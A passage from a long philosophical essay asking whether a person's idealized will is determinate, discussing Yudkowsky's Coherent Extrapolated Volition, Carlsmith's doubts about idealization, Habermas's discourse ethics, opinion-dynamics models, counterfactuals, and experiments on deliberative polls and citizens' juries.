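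Distance measures how hard it would be to explain a person's idealized will to their present self, and how firm the steps towards it were. Fred moves a short distance when he is told that the diamond is in the other box, because he would agree at once. Giving up the murder is a medium distance away, since he would need long education and argument before it seemed obvious. At a long distance, the present Fred would find his own idealized will incomprehensible. The old man's move from the plough to the visits is probably no more than a medium distance, since he came round to them in one evening.

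Yudkowsky thought that people should rarely extrapolate one another's wills beyond short distances, because they do it badly and like to interfere. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, others should accept his decision. By this standard, the helper may suggest visits to the old man but shouldn't cancel the plough.

### When the AI may act

The AI acts on wishes that many people's idealized wills strongly share, with little spread or muddle and no strong opposition. Yudkowsky meant strength and clarity to count as well as numbers, so a weak, muddled preference among 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10%. Preventing something also takes less agreement than bringing something about. Suppose there is an 80% chance that people's distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody now can understand. Yudkowsky thought this might not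 justify filling people's lives with cheesecake, but probably would justify stopping anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes. In a simpler example from Arbital, the AI should stop people from being turned into paperclips, which nearly everyone wants to avoid, but should not intervene over pizza toppings, on which people differ.

By the end of the 2004 text, Yudkowsky had already given less weight to his rules about how much agreement an action needs. He worried that the rules would make it too hard for people to replace the whole procedure with a better one, and CEV was mainly meant to determine what people would want in its place.

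CEV doesn't assume that everything about an idealized will is settled. Yudkowsky wrote that, because of quantum uncertainty, "no definite answer may exist even in principle". If Fred spent years learning enough to design an AI, he would probably design different ones in different branches of quantum history. Where humanity's future depends on decisions people have not yet made, the AI should leave the options open and wait. If spread (unpredictability) and muddle (self-contradiction) are too great, it should call a programmer or shut down safely rather than guess. Yudkowsky also accepted that humanity might want nothing coherent.

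If different discussions would lead people to want different things, that would therefore not refute CEV. It would add to the spread and leave the AI with less to do. The AI might still be able to make some predictions, because groups can be easier to predict than individuals. Yudkowsky imagined an AI that is 99% confident that between 78% and 82% of people would agree with a proposal, though it may be unable to identify which people.

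A defender could also say that the facts about the old man that afternoon settled only the odds, perhaps 70% for visits and 30% for something else. That claim is much weaker than the one about the sugar lump. A helper who knew the odds exactly would still have to choose for him or wait.

### Carlsmith's doubts

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith had been sympathetic to the idea that what is valuable for a person depends on what an idealized version of them would value. In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith (2021) argues that choosing the idealization already involves choosing values. He imagines a robot, Clippy, with the instruction "maximize paperclips" written in a particular slot in its design. Its makers could give it vastly more knowledge and then check that the instruction was unchanged. Humans have no such slot, and their values are mixed up with their beliefs and habits. Because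 the theory also counts whatever idealization produces as a person's true values, nobody can check whether the process has preserved them.

For example, suppose a novel containing no falsehoods or errors of logic turns most of its readers into egoists, and an altruist learns that it would do the same to her. If her idealized self has to know everything, it presumably reads the novel, becomes an egoist and is grateful for the change. Before reading it, she would call this brainwashing. Carlsmith doubts there is a fact about whether the altruist or her idealized self is right.

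He considers three ways to choose the procedure:

- It could rest on something independent of the person's attitudes, such as full information. But information doesn't tell people how to weigh desires that conflict, and they might end up with different values if they learned the same things in a different order.
- It could follow the person's present views about how to reflect. These may conflict too, and nothing would then correct them if they were mistaken.
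- It could follow the views they would have after idealization. But this is circular, like asking a group to choose a voting system by using the best voting system. Someone brainwashed into caring only about paperclips might well endorse the brainwashing.

One reply is that many procedures may give roughly the same result, which would make the choice among them unimportant, but nobody knows whether they do. Another is to accept some indeterminacy. Carlsmith himself observes that hardly any plausible idealized self wants to spend its life eating bricks, so a person who did so would be making a mistake even if their idealized selves disagreed about much else. This seems the strongest reply, and it fits CEV's rule of acting only where wishes agree.

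A commenter on the essay suggests idealizing a person in small steps, with the person at each step approving the next, and Carlsmith finds this reasonable. The helper might first tell the old man how often the road closes, then ask that slightly better-informed man whether he wants to hear what his neighbours think. The commenter concedes that even simple steps involve value judgements and can shift the balance between a person's conflicting desires. The old man may be able to trust such a path, but there could be more than one.

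Carlsmith concludes that people partly have to create their values by choosing, and that they can treat their hypothetical selves as advisors without having to obey them. Yudkowsky came close to this in 2004, when he wrote that humanity would probably have to find some answers "the hard way, by making the decision". Neither says that the decision has to come out of an argument with other people. If the old man's will is open only because he hasn't decided how much his pride matters to him, he could decide that alone.

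## Does formation in discourse make an idealized will indeterminate?

Suppose that the old man could not have settled the matter alone, and that Habermas was right about why: he had to argue with his neighbours to work out what he wanted. It doesn't follow that he had no definite idealized will that afternoon. "He needed the discussion" could mean any of these:

- His idealized will was already settled, but only discourse could let anyone find it out. Call this the epistemic claim.
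- Different admissible discourses would have left him with different wills. This is the path-dependence claim. An admissible discourse is any possible discussion that meets the stated conditions of fairness and openness, such as the rules Habermas took from Alexy.
- A will counts as his own considered will only once he has formed it in actual discourse. This is the constitutive claim.

The epistemic claim does not make an idealized will indeterminate. It implies only that nobody can yet know what that will contains. The helper should be modest about guessing, but there is still a fact to guess at.

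If the path-dependence claim is true, there may be no determinate will to guess. The old man would have asked for visits if the conversation had turned to the days when nobody came by, and for an alarm button by his bed if it had turned to ambulances. Both conversations could have been fair, and nothing about him that afternoon favored one over the other. Anyone who insists that one of them got him wrong would have to say what it got wrong without relying on a third conversation.

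The constitutive claim produces indeterminacy even if every fair conversation would have ended with the visits. Everybody at a wedding may know that the bride will say yes, but she isn't married until she says it. Similarly, the old man had not yet formed the will that everybody could predict. The constitutive claim would still hold even if the evening could be predicted perfectly. Whether anyone may act on a discussion that nobody has held is then a question about authority.

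### Which claims Habermas supports

Habermas's remarks about needs somewhat support the epistemic claim, since they suggest that people can be wrong about what they need. But ruling out the bad interpretations might still leave several good ones.

Habermas's remarks about norms lean towards the constitutive claim. In 1998 he described the social world as historical and bound up with its members' intentions, beliefs and practices, so that agreement can help to make a norm valid. A year later, in *Truth and Justification*, he went further and held that a norm's validity simply is its acceptability under ideal conditions of justification. According to the older Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, he also holds that a person's moral judgement is fully reasonable only if it comes out of actual discourse with everyone affected.

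These statements are about norms and moral judgements. Applying them to the old man's wish for company requires a further premise, perhaps that his considered will belongs to the social world as a norm does. That isn't far-fetched, since Habermas counted intentions as part of the social world. But he also recommended testing what people say about their feelings against their behaviour, which makes sense only if the feelings already exist.

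Habermas gives the path-dependence claim the least support. On moral questions he more or less denied it, since he thought that people who argue about a norm have to suppose that there is a single right answer. On ethical questions, such as Tom's choice of medicine, he didn't expect everyone to find the same reasons convincing, but that concerns agreement between people. Tom might end up in medicine whether he talks to his sister or to his old teacher, even if he never persuades his sister. Anyone who argues from Habermas that a person has several possible idealized wills is therefore extending his view and needs evidence that Habermas didn't supply.

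### Comparing possible discussions

A little notation makes the path-dependence claim easier to test. Let o(i, d) be the will that person i would have after admissible discourse d, with everything about i fixed as it was before the discussion. Then:

- i's idealized will is determinate if o(i, d) is the same for every d.
- It is partly determinate if the outcomes differ but share some content.
- Otherwise there is at best a probability distribution over wills.

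The visits and the alarm button share some content, because either way the old man wants somebody to find out if he is in trouble while the road is closed. But the shared content has to be more than a list of the alternatives, because any two outcomes have "one or the other" in common. A reasonable test is whether the shared content rules out something the helper might otherwise have done, such as spending all the money on a plough.

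The probability distribution partly describes the old man's neighbours. To say that he had a 70% chance of wanting visits, we need to know how likely each discussion was, and that depends on who was free that evening and who talks the most. If an ambulance driver moves into a house on the road in October, the odds change even though the old man hasn't. And if nothing makes one possible discussion more likely than another, there may be no distribution at all.

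The answer also depends on which discussions count as admissible. Stricter conditions exclude some discussions, which can reduce disagreement among the outcomes but cannot add to it. If the conditions were so strict that only one discussion could meet them, everybody's will would be determinate, but only because there would be no other outcome to compare.

According to the epistemic claim, o(i, d) is constant, but nobody can work out its value without holding a discussion. The constitutive claim is that before d has taken place, o(i, d) is not i's considered will, whatever its value.

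### Three neighbours and a winter fund

The bounded-confidence model, which Guillaume Deffuant and colleagues proposed in 2000, shows how the order of conversations could matter even if nobody bullies or deceives anyone. Each person's opinion is a number. People meet in pairs and compromise only if their opinions are already close enough. In the version that *Opinion groups formation and dynamics* (2012) describes, two people who compromise both move to the average of their opinions.

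Suppose the neighbours have a winter fund to divide between ploughing and visits. One neighbour would put 0.2 of it into visits, the old man 0.5, and another neighbour 0.8. When two people meet, both move to the midpoint of their shares if those shares differ by at most 0.35.

| | First neighbour | Old man | Second neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Old man meets the first neighbour first | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.8 |
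| Old man meets the second neighbour first | 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

Both results are final. In each, two people agree and are 0.45 away from the third, which is too far for another compromise. If the two neighbours meet first, nothing changes, because they are 0.6 apart. So the old man ends at 0.35 or 0.65, depending on which neighbour he talks to first. If meetings are random and every pair is equally likely, each result has a probability of one half.

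Some things are true in both orders. The old man always gives visits between a third and two thirds of the fund. The group's average also stays at 0.5, because, as *Statistical physics of social dynamics* (2007) notes, no meeting in this model changes the average. But nobody holds the average opinion at the end. A helper who averaged the old man's final opinions over the two possible evenings would get 0.5, which is where he started but not where either evening would have left him.

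The order in which the three people talk matters only if they are moderately open-minded. If they compromise only across gaps smaller than 0.3, none of them ever moves, and the old man's opinion is determinate at 0.5. If they are willing to compromise across gaps as large as 0.45, and keep meeting, all three approach 0.5 whatever order they talk in.

It also stops mattering if everyone talks at once. *Persuasion dynamics* describes a related model by Rainer Hegselmann and Ulrich Krause, who drew on earlier work about formal meetings. In their model, all opinions change at the same time. Suppose the three neighbours sit in one room, and each moves to the average of all opinions within 0.35 of their own, including their own. After one round they are at 0.35, 0.5 and 0.65. All three are now within 0.35 of each other, so after the next round they are all at 0.5. They agree when they hold a meeting,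 although with the same tolerance they split when they chat at each other's gates.

A crowd would split less easily than three people, because some people would hold views in between. *Statistical physics of social dynamics* reports that in simulations the number of final groups is roughly one divided by twice the threshold, on a scale from 0 to 1. A threshold of 0.35 gives a single large group. But *Persuasion dynamics* notes that some people whose turn comes late remain outside the main groups. So the group may be predictable even when some of its members aren't, as Yudkowsky expected.

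The model leaves out most of what Habermas cared about. Nobody in it gives a reason, learns a fact or thinks of a new description. The old man can move along a line from ploughing to visits, but he can't come up with the alarm button. *Diffusing opinions in bounded confidence processes* (2010) objects that people don't respond only to those who already think much as they do, and adds random changes of opinion to the model. Habermas could object more strongly that people who ignore anyone whose opinion is too far from their own aren't engaged in discourse. The example does show that a difference as innocent as who walks to whose gate first could change what a person ends up wanting, but it gives no reason to think this happens often.

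### "If they had talked"

The helper wants to know what the old man would have wanted if he and his neighbours had talked. Philosophers call claims about what would have happened counterfactuals, and the best-known accounts of them come from Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis. Roughly, "if A had happened, C would have happened" is true if, among the possible situations where A happens, C also happens in those most like the actual one. Stalnaker and Lewis disagreed about whether two situations can be equally like the actual one.

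The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Debates over Counterfactual Principles* illustrates this with an example Lewis took from W. V. Quine. The composer Bizet was French and Verdi was Italian. If they had been compatriots, would Bizet have been Italian, or would Verdi have been French? Lewis allowed ties in closeness, so for him neither "would" statement is true, though it is true that Bizet might have been Italian and that Verdi might have been French. Stalnaker did not allow ties, so for him one of the "would" statements has to be true. But he thought that closeness is vague. Each way of making it precise picks out one of the statements, and nothing settles which way is correct.

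Suppose that, in the case of the old man and the winter fund, both orders of conversation are equally close to what actually happened. On Lewis's account, it is false that he would have ended at 0.35 and false that he would have ended at 0.65, but true that he would have given visits at least a third of the fund. On Stalnaker's account, it is true that he would have ended at one particular figure, but there is no figure of which this is definitely true. So even if there must be an answer to what the old man would have wanted, as Stalnaker would grant, an AI designer cannot conclude that a machine could compute it, because no figure is definitely the answer.

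Again, only the shared content is true on every way of making closeness precise, so on both accounts the helper can treat the same things as settled. The accounts differ over probabilities. Most people say that if someone had flipped a certain fair coin, there is a 50% chance that it would have landed heads. This fits Stalnaker's account, on which "it would have landed heads" and "it would have landed tails" can each have a probability of one half. If both statements are false, as Lewis's account implies, it is hard to see how either could be 50% likely. On his account, the chance can instead go inside the statement, as in "if they had talked, there would have been an even chance of the old man's ending at 0.35." That seems to describe path dependence better, because it doesn't suggest that there is a hidden figure the helper is merely uncertain about.

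Both accounts can also produce a definite answer for a bad reason. Suppose the first neighbour had already put on his boots to walk over to the old man's gate. The closest situation in which the old man talks to anyone is then one where he talks to that neighbour first, and it is true that he would have ended at 0.35. But this is true because that neighbour happened to have his boots on, and one would want 0.35 to hold for other fair conversations too before calling it the old man's idealized will. Ordinary speech seems to support this requirement. People naturally take "if he had talked to one neighbour or the other, he would have wanted visits" as a claim about each neighbour, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that accounts based on closeness don't guarantee this.

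Hindsight makes the will look more settled than it was. Lewis and Stalnaker both accepted that if A and C actually happen, then "if A happened, C would happen" is true. If you bet on heads and the coin lands heads, someone who said "if you bet on heads, you'll win" was right, even though the coin could just as easily have landed tails. The old man did talk to his neighbours and ended up asking for visits. A helper who had predicted this would have been right, but that alone doesn't show that the old man was bound to ask.

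### Would a good enough discussion always end in the same place?

Perhaps outcomes differ only because discussions are cut short or leave somebody out. The three neighbours agreed once they all sat in one room, and real people might also agree if they had enough time and information. Habermas's view gives this idea some support. According to the older Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, he thought that anyone who claims a norm is right presupposes that everyone would agree to it if they could argue inclusively and reasonably for long enough.

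However, presupposing that something can happen doesn't mean it will. People who look for a lost key presuppose that they could find it, and often they don't. More importantly, every discussion could end in agreement without all of them reaching the same result. Reasonable people in one country could all agree to drive on the left, while those in another could all agree to drive on the right. What a given driver wanted would then depend on which discussion they had joined.

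This can be ruled out only if something steers every discussion towards the same result. The philosopher Cristina Lafont (2002), in *Realismo y constructivismo en la Teoría moral kantiana*, argues that moral discourse already presupposes such a thing, in the form of interests that people share before they start talking. People who argue about whether a norm is just assume that the question has one right answer. Lafont thinks this makes sense only if the norm either serves those shared interests or doesn't. She treats the existence of such interests as an open empirical question, but thinks that without them it would be pointless to ask whether a norm is just.

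She presses the point with a dilemma. Suppose first that "in everyone's interest" just means whatever people agree on under ideal conditions. Then the agreement can't be mistaken, and the mere fact that people agreed decides the matter. Lafont follows the philosopher Ernst Tugendhat, who described this as an act of collective choice rather than of reason. Suppose instead that we idealize the discussion until it can't go wrong. The participants would then need unlimited knowledge of the norm's consequences, of everything that people might yet learn, and of human interests themselves. Rules about taking turns or avoiding coercion couldn't supply that knowledge. And if the participants had it, they wouldn't need to convince each other, so the discussion would be superfluous.

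In the old man's case, this is a problem for anyone who hopes that convergence will make his idealized will definite while keeping discourse essential. If his idealized will is whatever a fair discussion produces, different discussions might produce different wills. If every ideal discussion must end with the visits because he really needs company, then he had that need all along, and discussion was at most the only way to discover it.

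José Luis López de Lizaga's *Ética del discurso y realismo moral* (2008) defends Habermas against Lafont and explains their disagreement with a distinction she borrows from John Rawls. In a criminal trial, the defendant either did it or didn't, and a properly conducted trial can still reach the wrong verdict. In a lottery, whoever holds the winning ticket is the rightful winner, and there is no further standard. Lafont argues that moral discourse resembles a trial because people can criticize an agreement that everyone has accepted, whereas nobody can call the result of a fair lottery unjust.

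López de Lizaga replies that critics of an agreement can always point to a fault in how people reached it. Some Spaniards in the early nineteenth century cheered King Ferdinand VII with the words "Long live our chains!" He argues that we can reject their consent because they lacked the education and freedom of speech to form an opinion freely, without needing a theory of what all human beings need. A norm may also have effects that nobody foresaw, and then people have to discuss it again. He adds that people in a practical discussion usually see themselves as trying to reach an agreement rather than discover something. He also quotes Habermas's reply that equal consideration of everyone's interests comes at the end of the process, not the beginning.

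This is a decent answer to Lafont, since it explains, without appealing to interests that existed before the discussion, how an agreement can be wrong. But it doesn't show that fair discussions would all reach the same result, and it makes that harder to believe. If no standard exists apart from the procedure, two faultless discussions that reach different results are both right. López de Lizaga accepts that on his view almost any norm could in principle win a reasoned consensus. He hopes to show case by case that agreement to an outrageous norm would have to rest on ignorance or deception.

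Even if Lafont is right, her common interests, which nobody can give up and still live as a rational being, cover only a small part of what people want. She points out that when a norm seems unjust, we don't see changing people's interests to fit it as a real alternative. That is convincing for food, safety and probably some human company, but it gives no reason to expect every discussion to lead to visits rather than an alarm button, or to lead Tom to medicine. Convergence therefore looks plausible for part of an idealized will, but there is little reason to expect it for the rest.

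### Evidence that would separate the claims

The ideal experiment would send the old man through one fair discussion, record what he wanted, restore him to his state that afternoon, and send him through another. If he wanted the same thing every time, the path-dependence claim would be false of him. Nobody can do this, so researchers have to assign similar people at random to different discussions, as in the experiments on repeated groups.

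Comparing the averages of such groups can hide path dependence. In the winter-fund example, the average is 0.5 whichever conversation comes first, yet the old man's own opinion differs by 0.3. Researchers who reported only averages would find perfect stability. To detect the path dependence, they would need to look at how individuals with similar starting points spread out, and to separate that spread from the ordinary variation in people's answers when they fill in the same questionnaire twice.

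The same caution applies to deliberative polls, devised by the political scientist James Fishkin. Organizers survey a representative sample of people, let them learn about an issue and discuss it in small groups, and survey them again. The result is supposed to show what the public would think if it had a better chance to consider the issue. Manon Revel and Théophile Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, point out that this is a counterfactual claim. They regard a people's will as indeterminate, because it has reasonable representations but never appears independently of some procedure. A single poll can't show whether they are right, since another fair poll on the same issue might have come out differently. And a public could lack a definite will even if each member had one, because there may be several fair ways to combine the members' wills.

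If similar people do end up wanting very different things after separate discussions, researchers could bring them together and let each side hear the arguments that persuaded the other. If they then agree, the first discussions were probably just incomplete. The evidence for path dependence would be stronger if people understood both sets of arguments, kept their different preferences, and each felt that their own discussion had shown them what they had wanted all along. The old man might leave one meeting thinking "that was what I was after" about the visits, but might have thought the same about the alarm button after a different meeting. His feeling of having discovered what he wanted would then be poor evidence that he already had that preference before the meeting.

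The epistemic claim, that discourse is the only way to find out what people would want after a discussion, would be false if someone could reliably forecast this for each person using only facts about them from beforehand. The forecasts would have to beat simple guesses, such as that people will keep the opinion they came with. They would also have to work across different fair discussions, because a forecaster who knows who will take part may only have learned how that particular group affects people. Failed forecasts would be harder to interpret, because the will may be settled but too difficult to work out, or it may not be settled at all.

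None of these results could refute the constitutive claim. Even if a machine had correctly forecast the outcome for every household on the road for ten winters, someone who accepts the claim could still maintain that the old man had not made up his mind by that afternoon. Persuading them otherwise would require an argument about what makes a will somebody's own.

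## Experiments on how discussion changes preferences

Experiments can show how far people's preferences move when they discuss something, and to some extent why, but they can't settle what makes a will somebody's own. There is a fair amount of evidence on whether discussion itself changes preferences or whether information and private thought account for most of the change, but much less on whether the same people would have formed different preferences after a different discussion.

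### A weekend in Manchester

The first deliberative poll, on crime, took place in Manchester in April 1994. Interviewers surveyed 869 people from across Britain, and 301 of them came to discuss the issue for a weekend. Beforehand they received a booklet with the main proposals and the arguments for and against each. They talked in twenty randomly assigned small groups and questioned experts and politicians from the three main parties. On Sunday they filled in the same questionnaire again.

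*Considered Opinions*, by Luskin, Fishkin and Jowell, reports that the average answer changed by more than chance would explain on 35 of 52 questions. On a five-point scale, support for sending more offenders to prison fell from 3.68 to 3.19, and support for the right to stay silent under police questioning rose from 2.81 to 3.19. Participants became somewhat less punitive, but large majorities still wanted the death penalty back.

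Some changes in individual answers don't show in the averages. Overall support for the death penalty was the same before and after, but only 58% of participants gave exactly the same answer both times. Some of the others probably picked an adjacent answer without changing their minds, as people do when they answer the same question weeks apart.

The participants also learned a lot. The share who knew that Britain had the largest prison population in Western Europe rose from 50% to 80%. On four of five topics, people who did well on the factual questions at the end had also moved further in the direction of the overall shift. Compared with a score of zero, a perfect score was associated with an extra shift of about 7 to 10% of the scale. This pattern is consistent with information changing people's minds, but it could also arise because people who pay close attention both learn more and reconsider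 more.

The Manchester poll had no randomly assigned control group. America in One Room, a deliberative poll held in the United States in September 2019, included a control group who stayed at home and answered the same questions as the participants. Lerner, Siu and Bradburn describe it as a national field experiment with more than 500 randomly selected registered voters. The voters discussed five subjects, which Participedia lists as the economy, health care, the environment, immigration and foreign policy. Fishkin and colleagues reported in 2021 that participants' policy views changed a lot compared with the control group's, and that Democrats and Republicans moved closer together. For example, Republican support for requiring undocumented immigrants to return home before applying to live in the country fell from about 80% to about 40%.

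The control group makes it very unlikely that the whole country was changing its mind at the same time, but it doesn't show which part of the experience mattered. People at a deliberative poll read a booklet, look forward to the event, talk to their families about it, hear experts, argue in small groups and carry on over dinner. Any of these could have caused most of the change.

### Separating talk from everything else

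*Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects*, by Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues, describes an experiment in New Haven, Connecticut, that separated some of the effects of deliberation. In March 2002, 133 people from the city and its surrounding towns discussed whether to expand the local airport and whether towns should share the property tax they collect from new businesses. Half of the small groups started with the airport and half with tax sharing. Everyone filled in a questionnaire before the event, when the groups switched issues, and after the event. By the time of the switch, everyone had received the same booklet and had the same time to think about both issues, but each person had formally discussed only one of them.

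Discussion made a large difference to people's views on tax sharing. The researchers used a scale from −1 to 1, on which higher numbers meant preferring voluntary or state-encouraged sharing to each town keeping its own revenue. People who had just discussed tax sharing had moved up by 0.313, while those who had discussed the airport instead had barely moved (−0.012). When the airport group then discussed tax sharing, they moved up by 0.318.

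The airport results were much weaker. People who had discussed the airport moved by 0.168 towards ending passenger flights, and people who hadn't moved by 0.085, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Farrar and colleagues think this is because the airport was already a familiar issue. In the previous year the main local newspaper had run 74 articles about it and had mentioned tax sharing only seven times. Participants had probably already heard most of the arguments, and may have discussed most of them too.

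This is good evidence that the sessions, rather than reading and chatting at home, changed minds on an unfamiliar issue. But the experiment doesn't separate the effect of discussion from the effect of information, because each session combined small-group talk with questions to a panel of experts. The people who discussed tax sharing first also learned far more about it. Their score on two factual questions about it rose by 40 percentage points before the changeover, compared with 6 points for the others.

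*The Importance of Context and the Effect of Information and Deliberation* (Thompson, Escobar and colleagues, 2021) describes a 2011 citizens' forum in Ireland whose organizers gave a control group the same information packs as the participants but no discussion. The control group changed their opinions less than the participants did. Some of this difference may be due to attention rather than discussion, since people who get a pack in the post can leave it unread.

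### The jury on the Bloomfield Track

The best-known evidence that discussion matters less than one might think comes from a citizens' jury on the Bloomfield Track, a rough 30-kilometre road through the rainforest of far north Queensland, Australia. When a bulldozer cut the road in the 1980s, protesters buried themselves up to their necks to stop the work, and people were still arguing about it some fifteen years later. A citizens' jury is a small group of randomly selected people who hear witnesses and then try to agree on recommendations. *Deliberation in the Wilderness* (Niemeyer and Blamey, 2005) reports what happened when twelve people from the region spent four days considering the road's future.

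On the first day the jurors visited the track. They spent the next two days hearing witnesses, among them an engineer, reef and rainforest scientists, a tour operators' representative and local mayors. The fourth day was for discussing the evidence and writing a report. Before and after, each juror privately ranked five options. Counting their first choices gives this picture:

| Option | First choice before | First choice after |
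|---|---|---|
| Seal the road with bitumen | 2 | 0 |
| Upgrade it for ordinary cars | 1 | 0 |
| Stabilize the worst spots | 4 | 2 |
| Leave it as it is | 3 | 3 |
| Close it | 2 | 7 |

Eleven of the twelve jurors changed their first choice. Seven had originally ranked closing the road last, and three of those ended up ranking it first.

The jurors also filled in a questionnaire at the end of the third day, after hearing the witnesses but before the day set aside for discussion. Goodin and Niemeyer found in *When Does Deliberation Begin?* that the jurors' attitudes had changed more by then than they did during the formal discussion. They argue that much of what people call deliberation happens inside each person's head.

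The study provides limited evidence because it involved only twelve people and one road. The information phase may also have changed minds more because it came first and lasted about three times as long as the discussion phase, giving it more opportunity to do so. Goodin and Niemeyer reply that the changes were neither steady nor proportional to the time spent.

Later research also suggests that people's attitudes change more when they receive information than when they discuss it. Thompson and colleagues studied three juries on wind farms in Scotland, with 47 members altogether. Each jury met for one day of evidence and, two or three weeks later, for one day of discussion. On a scale of attitudes to wind power from −12 to 12, the jurors' average fell by 3.11 points on the day of evidence, by 0.02 in the weeks between, and by 0.81 on the day of discussion. The two phases lasted equally long,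 so their length doesn't explain the difference. Their order doesn't seem to explain it either, because citizens' assemblies in Canada that held discussions both before and after the information sessions also found the information sessions more influential.

A more serious difficulty is that people talked throughout the information phase. The Bloomfield jurors met to identify the issues before the first witness appeared, and withdrew for up to twenty minutes after each presentation to work out questions together. The Scottish jurors also prepared their questions in groups, and chatted over lunch. Thompson and colleagues conclude that people deliberate during the information phase and also receive information during the deliberation phase, so nobody should credit either phase with too much.

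The weeks between the Scottish meetings also give some reason to doubt that private thought is the main thing that changes opinions. Nearly nine in ten jurors looked for more information in that time, in the handbook, online or from family and friends, but their average opinion hardly moved. They may already have done most of their thinking by then, but their opinions changed mainly on a day when they met in person.

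### Deliberation within

In *Reflective Democracy*, the political philosopher Robert Goodin (2003) proposed "democratic deliberation within". Because millions of people can't all talk to each other, he suggested that each person imagine being in other people's positions and conduct the argument privately.

The jury studies support this position, at least for opinions about policy. If most of the change comes from taking in information and thinking it over, a helper who knows how someone thinks may not need to reproduce a whole conversation. The old man on the rural road would have to know that his neighbour minds the days when nobody comes by, but he might not have to hear her say so at a meeting or argue about it with the man who thinks she is being sentimental.

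Other people still play a part in Goodin's account. While the jurors listened to the witnesses, they knew they would soon have to defend their opinions in front of eleven others, and Goodin and Niemeyer think this made them listen and reflect differently. Somebody who expects no discussion may think less carefully. That would be a problem for a government hoping that citizens will deliberate alone in front of the television, but a smaller one for extrapolation, because one can extrapolate what the person would think if they expected to have to defend their opinions.

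Habermas's objection to Kant, that people fill in the gaps in other lives from their own, applies to Goodin too. The Bloomfield jury is an uncomfortable example. The jurors' bus was running late, so it turned back at a steep range about 10 kilometres before the river and the communities they had planned to visit. At the range, they got out and stood in the rainforest. Niemeyer and Blamey regard this as a turning point, because the jurors afterwards took the forest's value more seriously. The jurors had not reached the communities, so they had to imagine how isolated the people there were.

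Niemeyer, in *How Deliberation Happens*, disputes the premise that people deliberate well alone, arguing that they reason poorly by themselves but not in groups. Mendelberg, in *The Deliberative Citizen*, reviews several literatures on group discussion and finds that talk sometimes produces the empathy and open-mindedness theorists hope for and sometimes backfires. Both could be right even if Goodin is also right about where most of the change in a citizens' jury comes from, because people might think best alone shortly before or after someone else challenges them.

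Some of a discussion's effects may also reach people who weren't there. In a Finnish field experiment on forest policy, published in 2026, people who read a citizens' jury's statement learned more about the issue, according to the University of Turku's *Citizens’ Jury Statement Increased Readers’ Knowledge of the Issue*. Learning more about an issue doesn't necessarily change what people want, but in Manchester the two tended to go together.

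### Would the same people end up in the same place?

The Bloomfield rankings are a small natural test of how well people's initial stated preferences predict their final ones. One juror, who called himself Keith, arrived with the same ranking of the five options as another juror. Both preferred to leave the road as it was and ranked closing it last. They saw the same forest, heard the same witnesses and sat through the same discussions. Afterwards, the other juror ranked closure first, while Keith wanted to stabilize the worst spots and ranked closure fourth. Two others who shared a starting ranking also finished with different first choices.

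Keith had driven the track several times years before, and on the site visit he was struck by how much vegetation had grown back. Someone who knew this might have predicted that he would worry less about the road's effects. So the case shows only that a forecaster would have needed to know more about Keith than his opinions, not that his will was open.

Niemeyer and Blamey suspect that if the bus had been on time, meeting the isolated communities might have helped the road's supporters, just as standing in the forest helped its opponents. They speculate that such accidents will make outcomes vary however well the organizers design the process, and they recommend that governments pay attention to the jurors' reasons rather than their final votes. If they are right, this is an example of path dependence. But there was only one jury, so nobody can say whether the vote would have changed.

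Sociologists have used simpler settings to observe how several groups develop separately from the same starting point. In a study known as Music Lab, Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts (2006) let about 14,000 visitors to a website listen to 48 songs by little-known bands and download those they liked. Some visitors saw only the names of the songs and bands. The rest were randomly assigned to one of eight separate "worlds", where they could also see how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. The counts in every world started at zero.

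Song rankings diverged across the eight worlds. A song called "Lockdown" came 26th among listeners who couldn't see the download counts, but first in one world and 40th in another. Quality, measured by what people downloaded when they chose independently, still had some influence. The outcome was partly determinate, in the terms used for idealized wills, because the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but songs in between could finish almost anywhere.

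Michael Macy and colleagues (2019) applied the same method to politics in *Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization*. They asked more than 4,500 Democrats and Republicans about issues on which neither party had yet taken a clear side. In some worlds, people answered without knowing what others thought. In the rest, they could see which party's supporters had so far been more in favour. Large gaps between the parties opened up when people could see this, but which party ended up more in favour could depend on the first few people to answer. For example, Democrats were more in favour of using artificial intelligence to catch online criminals in one world, while Republicans were in another.

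A Republican in that study could have taken either side, depending on which experimental world the researchers had assigned them to, and would presumably have felt sincere both times. This makes present opinions a less reliable guide to what people deeply want, but it counts for much less against idealized wills, because nobody in either experiment gave a reason. People saw only which side or song was popular. Habermas would not call that discourse, and a defender of extrapolation would say that better-informed people wouldn't pick a policy because their party had backed it first. The experiments are well designed for testing path dependence, but they don't show how argument changes preferences.

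### Groups that move to extremes

Exchanging reasons can also push people in different directions. Since the 1960s, psychologists have found that like-minded groups tend to hold a more extreme version of their initial view after discussing it, an effect called group polarization. Members mostly hear arguments for one side, and they may also want to agree with the others.

In *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007), David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie describe an experiment with about 60 people in Colorado. Small groups from liberal Boulder and from conservative Colorado Springs discussed climate change, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. The Boulder groups became more liberal, the Colorado Springs groups became more conservative, and views within each group became more similar. No one joined a group from the other town, so the study doesn't show how a Boulder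 resident's views would have changed in a Colorado Springs group, though they would probably have changed differently.

Something similar may have happened in Scotland. The wind-farm juries in Aberfeldy and Helensburgh started about 4 points apart on the 24-point scale of attitudes to wind power. By the end they were more than 10 points apart, mainly because Helensburgh had become much more hostile. This does not by itself show that one process can produce two wills, because the juries came from different places. Aberfeldy had lived with a large wind farm, while Helensburgh faced a proposal for one and had a nuclear submarine base nearby that employed many people. In Helensburgh, several people who had told the recruiters that they moderately supported wind energy did not turn up, and the one supporter on the jury reported feeling alone throughout.

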